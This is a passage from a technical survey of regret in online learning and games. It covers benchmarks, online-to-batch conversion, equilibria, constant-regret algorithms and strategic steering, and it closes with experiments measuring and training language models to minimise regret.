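| Tracking regret | All losses | Switch $k$ times | Order $\sqrt{kT\ln(NT/k)}$ |
| Dynamic regret, numbers from 0 to 1 | All losses | Move a total distance $P$ | $\sqrt{(1+2P)T}$ |
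| Interval regret | All losses | Choose an interval of $m$ rounds and play one action in it | Order $\sqrt{m\ln(NT)}$ |
| Swap regret | All losses and the learner's actions | Replace each action by a fixed rule | $\sqrt{(TN\ln N)/2}$ |
| Regret to the best action sequence | All losses | Play any action in any round | Linear in $T$ |
| Competitive ratio, one-dimensional convex costs | All costs | Choose any sequence, paying for moves | Ratio of 2 if the learner sees each cost before acting |
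| Regret to the non-causal controller | All disturbances | Choose any controls | $\gamma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ |
| Regret to a lookahead controller | The next $k$ disturbances | Follow a fixed rule that uses them | No general rate; dynamic programming finds the optimum for each system |

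## What low regret is worth

A learner's total loss is its benchmark's loss plus its regret, so low regret means low loss only when the benchmark's loss is also low. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is not sure that regret against Hannan's benchmark is useful in itself. In *Should Have Known Better* (2026), written for his graduate seminar, he points out that the learner and the benchmark player differ in both information and freedom to act. The learner can choose any move but lacks information that the benchmark player has and can hardly use. In *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), he calls this benchmark "an omniscient player forced to play the same move every time".

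His example is predicting a sequence of two colours, red and blue. If the opponent's sequence has as many reds as blues, the omniscient player gets half of them right. Someone who guesses at random also gets half right on average, and so has zero regret on average without any ability to predict the sequence.

In *Calibrated Games* (2026), Recht similarly complains that we tend to take good forecasts as a sign of knowledge, even though a forecaster who knows the scoring rule in advance can do well just by correcting past errors. Suppose the test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The rule "guess 0, then repeat the last bit" passes it on every sequence, because its forecasts are the outcomes shifted by one round, so the two totals never differ by more than 1. On the bits 1101110110, it forecasts seven ones, the correct number, but six of its ten forecasts are wrong.

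*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that pass much harder tests of a similar kind, such as whether it rains on 20 per cent of the days with a 20 per cent forecast. Like these methods, Hedge only keeps track of past results, so any expertise has to come from the policies in its comparison class.

Recht finds regret reasonable when a fixed action is the best that anyone could do. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive one at a time, and treatment A cures 60 per cent of those who receive it while treatment B cures 50 per cent. Even a doctor who knew these rates could do no better than always using A, so regret here measures how many cures a learner loses by not knowing them. A learner who tries each treatment on 100 patients, then gives the rest whichever did better, has about an 8 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one. Its expected regret is about 16 cures,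 compared with 50 for a learner who splits the patients equally throughout.

His other defence is that regret bounds are easy to prove and imply results in machine learning and game theory that people do care about.

### From regret to new examples

Ordinary machine learning aims to use past data to choose one policy that will do well on new data. Let $f(w,z)$ be the loss of policy $w$ on example $z$, and suppose $f$ is convex in $w$. If the examples $z_1,\dots,z_T$ are independent draws from one distribution, the expected loss of $w$ on a new example is $F(w)=\mathbb{E}f(w,z)$.

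Run an online learner on the examples, so that it picks $w_t$ before seeing $z_t$, and suppose its regret is at most $B_T$. Then for any fixed policy $u$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(w_t,z_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(u,z_t)+\frac{B_T}{T}.$$

Now average both sides over the draws. Because the learner is causal, $w_t$ depends only on earlier examples, so $z_t$ is a new example for it and $f(w_t,z_t)$ averages to $\mathbb{E}F(w_t)$. On the right, $f(u,z_t)$ averages to $F(u)$. Let $\bar w$ be the average of $w_1,\dots,w_T$. Convexity implies that its loss is at most the average of the individual losses, so

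$$\mathbb{E}F(\bar w)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}F(w_t)\;\le\;F(u)+\frac{B_T}{T}.$$

This is *online-to-batch conversion*. Choosing the comparator $u$ no longer requires knowing the examples in advance, since $u$ can be the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is fixed before any are drawn.

With 1,000 policies and 10,000 examples, Hedge's regret is at most 186. If we average its probabilities over the rounds, the resulting mixture has an expected error rate at most 1.9 percentage points above the best policy's, on average over possible sets of examples. Applying the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality to the learner's losses and then to the best policy's adds 152 to the 186 each time, so the gap is at most 4.9 points with probability at least 98 per cent.

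The averaging is necessary because a learner could do well for 9,999 rounds and then choose a useless policy in the last one, which would raise its regret by at most 1. If the losses are not convex, one can instead pick a round at random and use the policy from that round. Its expected loss is the average over the rounds.

The same argument turns online algorithms into methods for minimising an average loss from random samples. Lecture slides by Orabona (2024) give two examples, online gradient descent and AdaGrad, a variant that adapts its step sizes. Both have regret of order $\sqrt T$ on adversarial losses, so their optimisation error falls like $1/\sqrt T$.

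The independence assumption can be relaxed somewhat. The notebook *Low-Regret Learning* points to a result by Alekh Agarwal and John Duchi that covers dependent data, provided the dependence fades quickly enough. In *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, Lugosi and Neu (2023) use regret to analyse learning algorithms that are not online. They imagine a game in which an online learner competes with the algorithm to predict the gaps between its losses on the training examples and on new data. A bound on the online learner's regret then limits how far the algorithm's training error can understate its true error.

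### Two players with opposite interests

In a zero-sum game, let $A(p,q)$ be what the row player expects to pay the column player when they use the mixed actions $p$ and $q$. The players choose $p_t$ and $q_t$ in round $t$, and each has regret of at most $B_1$ and $B_2$ respectively:

$$\sum_{t}A(p_t,q_t)-\min_i\sum_{t}A(i,q_t)\le B_1,$$
$$\max_j\sum_{t}A(p_t,j)-\sum_{t}A(p_t,q_t)\le B_2.$$

When we add these, the payments that the players actually made cancel. Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the players' average mixed actions. Since $A$ is linear in each player's probabilities, dividing by $T$ gives

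$$\max_jA(\bar p,j)-\min_iA(i,\bar q)\;\le\;\frac{B_1+B_2}{T}.$$

The left side is the *saddle-point gap*. Neither player can gain more than this by switching from its average strategy while the other keeps its own, so a gap of zero means the averages are a Nash equilibrium. For two Hedge learners with ten actions each, the gap is at most 0.068 after 1,000 rounds and at most about 0.002 after a million.

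This also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. The row player can limit its loss to $\max_jA(\bar p,j)$ by playing $\bar p$, and the column player can secure at least $\min_iA(i,\bar q)$ by playing $\bar q$. Since the gap between these two values can be made arbitrarily small, the players' best guarantees must be equal.

The players do not have to know that they are in a zero-sum game, or even that they have an opponent. Recht describes the result as the basis of modern poker programs, which use counterfactual regret minimisation. But the result applies only to the average strategies, and the strategies in individual rounds may cycle forever.

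### What average play approaches in other games

Low regret leads to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a distribution over combinations of the players' actions. If a mediator drew a combination from it and privately told each player which action to take, no player would do better on average by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret does not usually lead to a Nash equilibrium. Hartline notes that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time in every two-player game.

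If every player's regret per round tends to zero, the distribution of past play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To prove this, suppose a mediator picks one of the $T$ past rounds at random and recommends that each player repeat its action from that round. A player who follows the advice has an expected loss equal to its actual average loss, while a player who commits to action $i$ has an expected loss equal to the average loss of always playing $i$. The most a player can gain by committing to a fixed action is therefore its regret per round, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium no player can gain this way.

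A coarse correlated equilibrium can still contain obvious mistakes. Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and both players lose 6 in a tie. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Each wins half the time, for an average of 0. Always playing rock would also have earned 0, and always playing paper or scissors would have lost 3.5 or 2.5 per round, so neither player has any regret. But whenever either player chose paper, the opponent chose scissors, and rock would have won. Low swap regret rules out this kind of mistake and leads to a correlated equilibrium.

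These outcomes are not necessarily worse than a Nash equilibrium, either. In this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, so they tie a third of the time and each loses an average of 2 per round.

### Regret that stays bounded

If all the players use a suitable algorithm, total regret need not grow at all. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, prove that with $n$ players, at most $d$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, every player's regret is at most

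$$96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln d)$$

for every $T$. With two players and ten actions, that is about 584, whether they play a thousand rounds or a billion.

This does not contradict the square-root lower bound, which comes from unpredictable losses. In a fixed game, an action's expected loss changes only when the other players change their probabilities. If they do this slowly, the expected losses in one round are a good prediction of those in the next.

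The algorithm makes use of this by adjusting its weights for the latest round. As before, let $r_t(i)$ be how much more the learner expected to lose in round $t$ than action $i$ did. The learner gives each action a weight $w_t(i)$ that depends on its total regret so far, then plays it with probability

$$p_t(i)\;\propto\;w_t(i)\big(1+4\eta\,r_{t-1}(i)\big).$$

To see why this helps, suppose that the learner could use $r_t$ in place of $r_{t-1}$. Regrets always average to zero under the learner's own probabilities, so

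$$\sum_iw_t(i)\,r_t(i)=-4\eta\sum_iw_t(i)\,r_t(i)^2.$$

The weights are the slopes of the single number that limits the learner's regret. The slopes would therefore lower that number by $4\eta^2\sum_iw_t(i)r_t(i)^2$, and its curvature would raise it by at most a sixth as much. Overall the number would fall, whereas in regret matching it can grow in every round. The real learner has to use $r_{t-1}$ in place of $r_t$, so it loses some of this benefit when the two differ. Soleymani and Piliouras set $\eta=1/(32\sqrt n)$, which is small enough to keep the players' strategies, and hence their losses, from changing too fast.

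The result also requires each player to see the exact expected loss of every action against the others' mixed strategies. If players saw only the actions the others drew, the lower bound would apply again. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, each player faces an opponent who in effect chooses by flipping a fair coin.

The new bound has a large constant, so with two players and ten actions it is smaller than Hedge's only after about 300,000 rounds. It requires about 58,000 rounds to guarantee play within 0.01 of a coarse correlated equilibrium, while Hedge's bound requires about 11,500. The new bound requires fewer rounds only for errors below about 0.002. If the other players don't cooperate, a safeguard that lowers $\eta$ limits the extra regret to $21\sqrt{T(2+\ln d)}$. The total bound over a million rounds is then about 44,000, compared with 1,073 for Hedge.

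This result followed rapid progress. In 2015 the best bound for general games grew like $T^{1/4}$, and in 2021 like $(\ln T)^4$. In 2026 two groups removed the dependence on $T$, with bounds of order $n^{21}(\ln d)^4$ and $n^3(\ln d)^2$. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) matches the order of Soleymani and Piliouras's bound, but its bound of $5120\sqrt n\ln d$ has a larger constant. Ha and Luo's method is based on Optimistic Hedge, which counts the latest loss twice. With a fixed learning rate, the regret of Optimistic Hedge can be exponential in $nd$. Ha and Luo avoid this by slowing down any player who is doing much better than its best fixed action, which keeps the game predictable for the others. Their method also runs efficiently on large sequential games such as poker, which nobody has yet shown for Soleymani and Piliouras's.

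Players can also move in turn, so that each action is played against both the opponent's previous move and its next one. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) studies *alternating regret*, a measure suited to this setting. It evaluates each loss twice, at the action chosen before the learner saw it and at the next action, and subtracts twice the comparator's loss. The optimal alternating regret is of order $\ln d$ for any $T$ large enough, even against an adversary. The second evaluation is not causal, since the learner has already seen the loss, and the be-the-leader lemma shows how valuable that one-round advantage is.

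### Working backwards from low regret

Economists also assume low regret when they model how people or programs behave. Hartline calls it a lower bound on rationality, because anyone who responds optimally has low regret, but so do many simpler learners. In online advertising auctions, bids often cycle and don't look like an equilibrium. Nekipelov and co-authors showed in 2015 how to use the low-regret assumption to infer from such bids what an advert is worth to a bidder.

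Suppose a bidder won 50 per cent of its auctions and paid an average of 20 cents per auction, counting those it lost. The records show that a certain higher bid would have won 60 per cent and cost 28 cents, and a certain lower bid 40 per cent and 13 cents. If winning is worth $v$ cents and regret is at most $r$ cents per auction, then

$$0.5v-20\ge0.6v-28-r\quad\text{and}\quad0.5v-20\ge0.4v-13-r,$$

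so $v$ is between $70-10r$ and $80+10r$. With no regret, winning is worth 70 to 80 cents. A regret of 1 cent per auction widens the range to between 60 and 90 cents. The analyst doesn't need to know which algorithm the bidder used.

*Estimation of Games under No Regret* (2026) applies a related method to pricing in a digital marketplace for used smartphones. It estimates the sellers' costs and finds lower markups than on centralised platforms.

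### When every fixed action is poor

In a changing market, a learner can match the best fixed price and still earn much less than it could have. Crippa, Gur and Light (2025), in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two sellers who can each charge 1 or 2. Customers become more sensitive to price halfway through the season. A price of 2 is better in the first half whatever the competitor does, and a price of 1 is better in the second.

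Under Crippa and colleagues' demand formula, a seller who changes its price once, at the right time, earns 0.72 per potential customer against a competitor who does the same. The best fixed price, 2, earns 0.62. A seller with zero regret could therefore earn 14 per cent less than one who changed its price, and the total shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the season.

In the simulations, both sellers used Exp3. Play approached the equilibrium in the first half but did not approach the new equilibrium after the change. Algorithms with low tracking regret can follow such changes if the changes are rare enough.

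### Steering a learner

An opponent who knows how the learner works can sometimes profit from it. The standard for comparison is what the opponent could earn by committing to a mixed action and letting the learner find its best response. This is the *Stackelberg value* of the game, and an opponent can obtain it from any no-regret learner simply by playing that mixed action in every round. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that an opponent can sometimes earn more. Hartline gives an example, here with the learner's payoff first and the opponent's second:

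| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Opponent plays Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent would like to play Down against Right, but if it commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Up often enough for Right to be the best response, its average payoff is at most 0.

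Suppose the opponent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a learner who always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The learner plays Left during the first half and builds up 50 points. It keeps playing Left for about 50 more rounds, until those points are gone, and then switches to Right. Middle is the best response to Down, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half and needs the whole second half to recover them. The opponent therefore earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in total.

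The learner ends with about 0 points. Always playing Left would have earned −450, and Middle and Right would each have earned 0, so the learner has essentially no regret. Hedge and the perturbed leader have the same vulnerability because they rarely play an action whose past total is far behind. Hartline also describes an earlier result by Braverman and co-authors that a seller can extract the full value of the goods from a buyer who learns this way, which is more than a monopolist could normally charge.

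Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent cannot beat the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions or low swap regret. If a learner has low swap regret, then over the rounds in which it played Right, Right must have been close to a best response to the opponent's mixture of actions in those rounds. The opponent could therefore have earned about as much by committing to that mixture from the start. In the example, the learner's 450 rounds of Right against Down would violate the best-response condition, since Middle would have earned 450 more.

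This protection does not extend to groups. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners with low swap regret each try to match a third player's bit, and the third player wants them to disagree. If that player committed to any biased coin, both learners would settle on the likelier bit and agree. But the learners see the same payoffs and run the same algorithm, so they always have the same probabilities, and the third player can keep these close to one half. The learners draw their bits separately, so they disagree about half the time.

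### Playing safe or minimising regret

In a zero-sum game, a player could ignore the opponent's past moves and always use the minimax strategy, which has the smallest worst-case expected loss. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, compare this with minimising regret in symmetric games, where both players have the same options and the minimax strategy breaks even at worst. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the minimax strategy is to choose at random. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected winnings are:

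| Opponent | Minimax play | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Any opponent | 0 | At least −148 |
| Plays rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | 0 | At least 852 |
| Always plays rock | 0 | At least 9,852 |

Minimax play breaks even in this game, however badly the opponent plays. Hedge risks losing an amount of order $\sqrt T$ for the chance to win an amount proportional to $T$. Its guarantee is better than break-even if some fixed action has an advantage of more than about 0.015 per round.

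A learner can reduce the risk to a constant by departing from the minimax strategy gradually. Suppose that it sees all the losses, and let $R$ be a bound on the regret of an ordinary algorithm. The learner follows that algorithm with probability $\alpha$ and the minimax strategy otherwise. It starts with $\alpha=1/R$, so it can lose at most $\alpha R=1$ compared with pure minimax play. If some fixed action gets $2R$ ahead of the minimax strategy, the algorithm must be at least $R$ ahead, so the learner has gained at least $\alpha R$. It then restarts the algorithm and doubles $\alpha$. The completed phases have gained at least 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the current phase can lose at most the next number in the series, which is 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones. The learner therefore never falls more than 1 behind minimax play.

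Even-Dar and co-authors introduced this method, called *phased aggression*, for full information. Müller and colleagues extend it to bandit feedback, using importance-weighted estimates of the losses. These estimates are bounded only if the minimax strategy plays every action with at least some probability $\delta$. If it always plays the same action, the learner can learn about the others only by taking a risk. Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that the learner then cannot keep its risk constant and also have low regret against every other action.

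With bandit feedback, the learner still risks losing at most 1 more than minimax play, and its regret against the best fixed action is of order $\sqrt T/\delta$, apart from logarithms. The constants matter here as well. Suppose a defeat in rock-paper-scissors counts as a loss of 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 0. Against an opponent who plays rock for 10,000 rounds, always playing paper would reduce the total loss by 5,000 compared with random play. The regret bounds for the separate phases add up to more than 8,000, so the learner has no guarantee of doing better than random play. Over 100,000 rounds, the reduction is 50,000 and the regret is at most about 32,000, so the learner is guaranteed to do better.

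## Language models measured by regret

A language model that reads a transcript of past rounds and then chooses an action is a causal algorithm, so we can calculate its regret as we would for Hedge. Its weights stay the same during play, so it can learn about the sequence only from the transcript. Unlike with Hedge, nobody has a formula for its choices, so the first evidence about its regret came from experiments.

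### Testing pre-trained models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic test of regret in language models in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, later published at ICLR. They worked mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. In each round, the model received the past losses of both actions as text and had to state its probability of choosing each action in the next round. The prompt did not mention regret or explain how to use the history. The losses ranged from 0 to 10 and were either drawn independently from a uniform or Gaussian distribution or followed a linear trend or a sine wave.

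No finite experiment can show that regret per round tends to zero, so Park and colleagues used two statistical tests. The first counts how often regret per round fell from one round to the next, and calculates how likely so many falls would be if falls and rises were equally likely. The second fits a straight line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the round number. A slope below 1 suggests sublinear growth, and a slope of 0.5 corresponds to growth proportional to $\sqrt T$.

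Both tests can mislead. A learner whose regret per round fell steadily from 0.5 towards 0.3 would pass the first, even though its total regret would grow linearly. Negative regret has no logarithm, so in the second test Park and colleagues use −10 in place of the logarithm, which can distort the slope.

The models passed in most cases, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than tuned versions of Hedge and the perturbed leader. The longest runs lasted 500 rounds. To keep the prompts short, GPT-4o saw only each action's total loss, and the fitted slopes were:

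| Losses | GPT-4o | Hedge | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian draws | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

When the number of rounds grows tenfold, regret grows about sevenfold with a slope of 0.85 and fourfold with a slope of 0.6. Some of the evidence for GPT-4o is also weak, with p-values of 0.09 in the first test on the sine wave and 0.5 in the second test on the linear trend.

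Independent draws are an easy test because follow-the-leader also does well on them. Good results on a sample of sequences cannot establish the no-regret property, which must hold for every sequence. Experiments are more informative when they find sequences on which a model does badly.

Park and colleagues also had models play each other in six standard two-player games and 100 random games with three or four players. Each model saw only its own past payoffs. The models' regret was mostly sublinear, and in most games it was often lower than that of the two standard algorithms.

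### Two sequences that defeated GPT-4

GPT-4 recognised the pattern in the alternating losses that make follow-the-leader perform badly, and predicted the next loss. It also had negative regret on a sequence that alternates at first and then consistently favours one action. Given only total losses, which hide the alternation, it had much higher regret on that sequence than the standard algorithms. The format of the transcript is therefore part of the algorithm being tested. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies this choice of format in repeated routing games, for example by giving models either their past payoffs or their past regrets.

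GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did fail on two other loss sequences. In the first, one action has a random loss between 9 and 10, the other has a loss of $25/t$ capped at 10, and the two swap roles every round. In the second, an adversary reads the model's probabilities and assigns a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. In 20 repetitions of each, neither test rejected linear growth in regret.

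In the second sequence, overconfidence causes regret. A learner that puts probability $p$ on its favourite action loses $10p$ in that round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. Regret therefore grows by an average of at least $10(p-\tfrac12)$ per round, which is 2 for a model that is always 70 per cent sure. To keep regret low, the model has to stay close to 50–50, as Hedge does when the actions' total losses are nearly equal.

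Park and colleagues suggest why a language model might have low regret. Suppose its training text contains noisy observations of some fixed hidden losses, followed by the action that is best for those losses. To predict that action well, the model must assign each action the probability, given the observations, that it is best. If the noise is Gaussian, these probabilities are the same as those of a learner that adds Gaussian noise to the past totals and follows the leader. The uncertainty in a total of $t$ observations is of order $\sqrt t$, so the added noise grows at the same rate as Hannan's.

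Real training text may not have this form, but the idea can be tested. A perturbed-leader model with fitted noise levels matched GPT-4's behaviour well on the sequences where GPT-4 had low regret, but did not match it on the two failures.

### Training on regret

Language models can also be trained to minimise regret. Park and colleagues do this with a *regret-loss*, which doesn't require labels for the correct actions. It approximates a model's worst regret over all loss sequences by sampling several sequences and giving most weight to those with the highest regret.

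They analyse a simple case with one sampled sequence at a time, squared regret, and a single layer of linear attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from earlier tokens. The model's action is a point in a ball instead of a list of probabilities. Under mild conditions, every best setting of the weights gives follow-the-regularised-leader after projection onto the ball. This method adds a penalty instead of noise to the past totals, and Hedge is the version with an entropy penalty.

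Training on random noise produces an algorithm that works on every sequence because the training minimizes squared regret. When losses are independent draws with mean zero, every causal learner has an expected loss of zero. All learners therefore have the same expected regret, and training on plain regret could not favor one over another. Since the mean is fixed, expected squared regret is smallest when regret varies least between sequences. With Cover's algorithm for bits, expected regret does not vary between sequences at all.

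In experiments, small transformers trained on regret-loss did about as well as follow-the-regularised-leader in both cases where GPT-4 had failed. GPT-4 still had lower regret than the transformers in repeated games.

Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, extend the analysis to probabilities over actions. With suitable weights, the layer outputs exactly Hedge's probabilities with learning rate $k$. They prove that the gradient of the squared regret is zero for some $k$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Training could therefore stop there, though a zero gradient does not show that the point is a minimum or that training would reach it. They prove a similar result for swap regret, where several attention heads serve as Blum and Mansour's copies.

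A full language model writes text, through which it is hard to differentiate regret. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, instead let a model play the same problem several times, keep the runs with the lowest regret, and fine-tune the model on those runs, including the reasoning it wrote. They then repeat the process. The table gives total regret over 50 rounds for Gemma 2 9B and 25 rounds for GPT-4o mini, both longer than the games used in training:

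| Model and losses | Average, before → after | Worst run, before → after | Regularised leader, average and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Gaussian | 20.6 → 20.5 | 137 → 93 | 28.0 and 50 |
| Gemma 2, uniform | 28.5 → 12.1 | 227 → 122 | 38.9 and 55 |
| Gemma 2, sine wave | 18.0 → 13.3 | 187 → 140 | 12.3 and 54 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gaussian | 27.4 → 25.6 | 57 → 53 | 27.2 and 40 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 → 17.1 | 71 → 40 | 24.2 and 39 |
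| GPT-4o mini, sine wave | 11.2 → 9.8 | 41 → 40 | 11.3 and 38 |

After training, the models usually had lower average regret than the regularised leader, but their worst runs were still worse than the leader's, and for Gemma 2 much worse. The worst runs matter because regret bounds concern the worst case. The gains under bandit feedback were less certain. For Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, a test comparing final regret before and after training gave a p-value of 0.28.

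Bandit feedback requires a model to try actions whose losses it does not know, and a model can fail to do this even when it knows it should. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about what to do 87 per cent of the time, but in 58 per cent of those cases it chose greedily among the actions it had already tried. Training the two smaller Gemma 2 models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning lowered their regret. *When Greedy Wins* also reports improvements over pre-trained models from imitating expert play and from reinforcement learning with a reward based on regret, but its subtitle mentions an "emergent exploitation bias".

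In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar still described regret minimisation, exploration and adaptation as unsolved for current language models. But the experiments they cite are from 2024 and 2025, which makes them weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Acting on a next-token prediction

Some questions about regret have the same answer whichever model is tested. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) study a predictor that gives a probability for each possible next state, such as an opponent's next move. A separate rule turns the prediction into an action. In bit prediction, the obvious rule is to guess the more likely bit.

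If the predictor has learned exactly the distribution that generates the sequence, the learner is in the same position as the informed learner in the minimax argument, so its expected regret against each fixed action is at most zero. Mohri and colleagues state this for the best action in hindsight, but their proof covers only actions chosen in advance, so it bounds pseudo-regret. On fair coin flips, even a perfect predictor has expected regret of about $0.4\sqrt T$ against the best action in hindsight.

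This protection does not hold outside the training distribution. The best response is deterministic, so an adversary can force a regret of at least 1/2 per round, however good the predictor is.

Mohri and colleagues therefore soften the response. If the predictor gives bit $a$ the probability $q(a)$, the learner guesses $a$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\sqrt T\,q(a)}.$$

In a run of 10,000 rounds, the learner guesses a bit 88 per cent of the time when its predicted probability is 0.51, and almost always when it is 0.55. The softening therefore matters only when the two bits have nearly equal predicted probabilities. It cannot correct for a predictor that always gives a 1 the probability 1/3, because the learner would almost always guess 0, even on a sequence of ones.

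It does work with a very simple predictor, the *Pólya urn*, which predicts each bit according to how often it has appeared, after adding one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1. Before round $t$, if bit $a$ has appeared $n_a$ times, its predicted probability is $(1+n_a)/(t+1)$. The number of appearances is $t-1$ minus the mistakes that always guessing $a$ would have made. Putting this into the softened response gives exactly Hedge with the learning rate

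$$\eta_t=\frac{\sqrt T}{t+1}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds the rate falls from 50 to 0.01, so the learner nearly follows the leader at first and becomes cautious later. The earlier bound for Hedge with a falling rate limits its regret to about 179, compared with 59 for a tuned constant rate. In general, Mohri and colleagues bound regret per round by order $(\ln T+\ln N)/\sqrt T$ on every sequence.

### Repairing a predictor

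The Pólya urn ignores every pattern except frequency, so replacing a good predictor with it would waste what the predictor knows. Mohri and colleagues instead keep the original predictor and add a check. After each round, they compare the regret of a learner who follows the original predictor with that of one who follows the urn. If the first regret per round ever exceeds the second by more than

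$$\frac{\ln N}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{8(1+\alpha)\ln T}{s}}$$

after $s$ rounds, the new predictor switches to the urn for good. The number $\alpha>0$ sets how much evidence it needs.

This check limits the learner's regret on every sequence. Both regrets use the same benchmark, so the learner's regret exceeds Hedge's by the difference in their losses. Before the switch, the learner's loss is never much higher than Hedge's, and afterwards it plays exactly as Hedge does. With $\alpha=1$ and 10,000 bits, the learner's regret is at most about 1,460, or 0.146 per round. Over a million bits, the bound is about 0.018 per round.

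The check rarely interferes when the original predictor is right. On sequences drawn from the predictor's own distribution, Hedge does no better on average than the best response, and softening that response worsens the average result by at most $\ln N/\sqrt T$ per round. A larger gap can therefore arise only by chance, and by the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, the probability that the check ever triggers is at most $N/T^{\alpha}$. The two predictors agree until it triggers, so this also bounds their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of sequences. In the example with 10,000 bits, this distance is at most 0.0002.

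The check requires knowing what the learner will use the predictions for. Mohri and colleagues remove this requirement for bits by monitoring many simple decision problems at once. In each problem, the best action changes at a different probability.

### When the context window is too short

Many language models can use only a limited number of recent tokens, which can make the repair fail. A predictor that sees only the last $L$ bits may be unable to tell whether its past predictions were right.

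Mohri and colleagues prove this with a *de Bruijn sequence*, a cycle of bits that contains every string of $L$ bits exactly once. For $L=3$, one example is 00010111. Rule A continues the cycle, so 000 leads to 1 and 001 leads to 0. Rule B always gives the opposite bit. Under either rule, each window of three bits comes from exactly one earlier window, so if the first three bits are random, all eight windows stay equally likely in every round. A predictor that sees only three bits therefore gets the same information under both rules. It would need a fourth bit to tell which rule produced the last one.

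Suppose a predictor with $L=T/2$ has learned rule A, and we try to repair it without lengthening its window. Let $x$ be the fraction of windows on which the new predictor gives rule A's bit a probability of at least 2/3. On the other windows it gives the opposite bit a probability of more than 1/3, so its distance from the original is at least $(1-x)/3$. If rule B generates the bits, following rule A increases regret, and Mohri and colleagues show that the expected regret per round is at least $x/3-1/4$. These two lower bounds add up to 1/12 for every $x$, so either the new predictor is at least 1/24 away from the original, or some sequence gives it a regret of at least 1/24 per round, and neither bound shrinks as $T$ grows.

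A learner that restarts Hedge every $L$ rounds has regret per round of order $1/\sqrt L$, so a short window does not by itself rule out low regret. The difficulty is combining low regret with faithful predictions of rule A.

Lengthening the window by $\Delta$ tokens solves the problem for two actions. The predictor uses $L$ tokens to make its original prediction and the extra $\Delta$ to check its recent performance. Because the window keeps moving, Mohri and colleagues imagine starting a new copy of the repaired predictor in every round, running it for $\Delta$ rounds, and averaging the responses of all the running copies. Each copy has low regret over its $\Delta$ rounds, so the average does too. Regret per round is of order $1/\sqrt\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors, and the distance from the original predictor is at most $\Delta^{-\alpha}$. Halving the regret per round takes about four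 times as many extra tokens, regardless of the original window's length.

### What small transformers learned

A transformer can carry out the repair with four additional layers, to within a small approximation error. The check mainly requires running averages, which attention can compute. Mohri and colleagues separately tested whether training would produce such weights, using three-block transformers that read sequences of 1,024 bits.

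The first transformer was trained on sequences in which each bit was 1 with probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. The second was trained on Pólya urn sequences. The third, "robust" transformer was trained on both kinds of data, but only on those urn sequences where the first transformer's regret per round had exceeded $1.5/\sqrt t$ at some round $t$. Its training ignored the part of each urn sequence before that point, so that it would learn to switch only after doing badly.

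All three transformers were tested on eight random processes, with 128 sequences from each. The processes were the original training process, its reverse, two with constant probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and four with probabilities that rose and fell periodically. The urn and robust transformers had vanishing regret on all eight. On the original training process, the robust transformer matched the first transformer's regret of about −0.16 per round. That is close to the best possible, since a learner who knows when the probabilities change is right two thirds of the time, while the better constant guess is right only slightly more than half the time. A learner who made the same guesses on the reversed process would have a regret of about +0.18 per round.

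The robust transformer stayed less close to the original than the theorem might suggest:

| Compared with the first transformer | Distance over whole sequences | Average distance per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, different random seed | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| Robust transformer | 0.76 | 0.020 |
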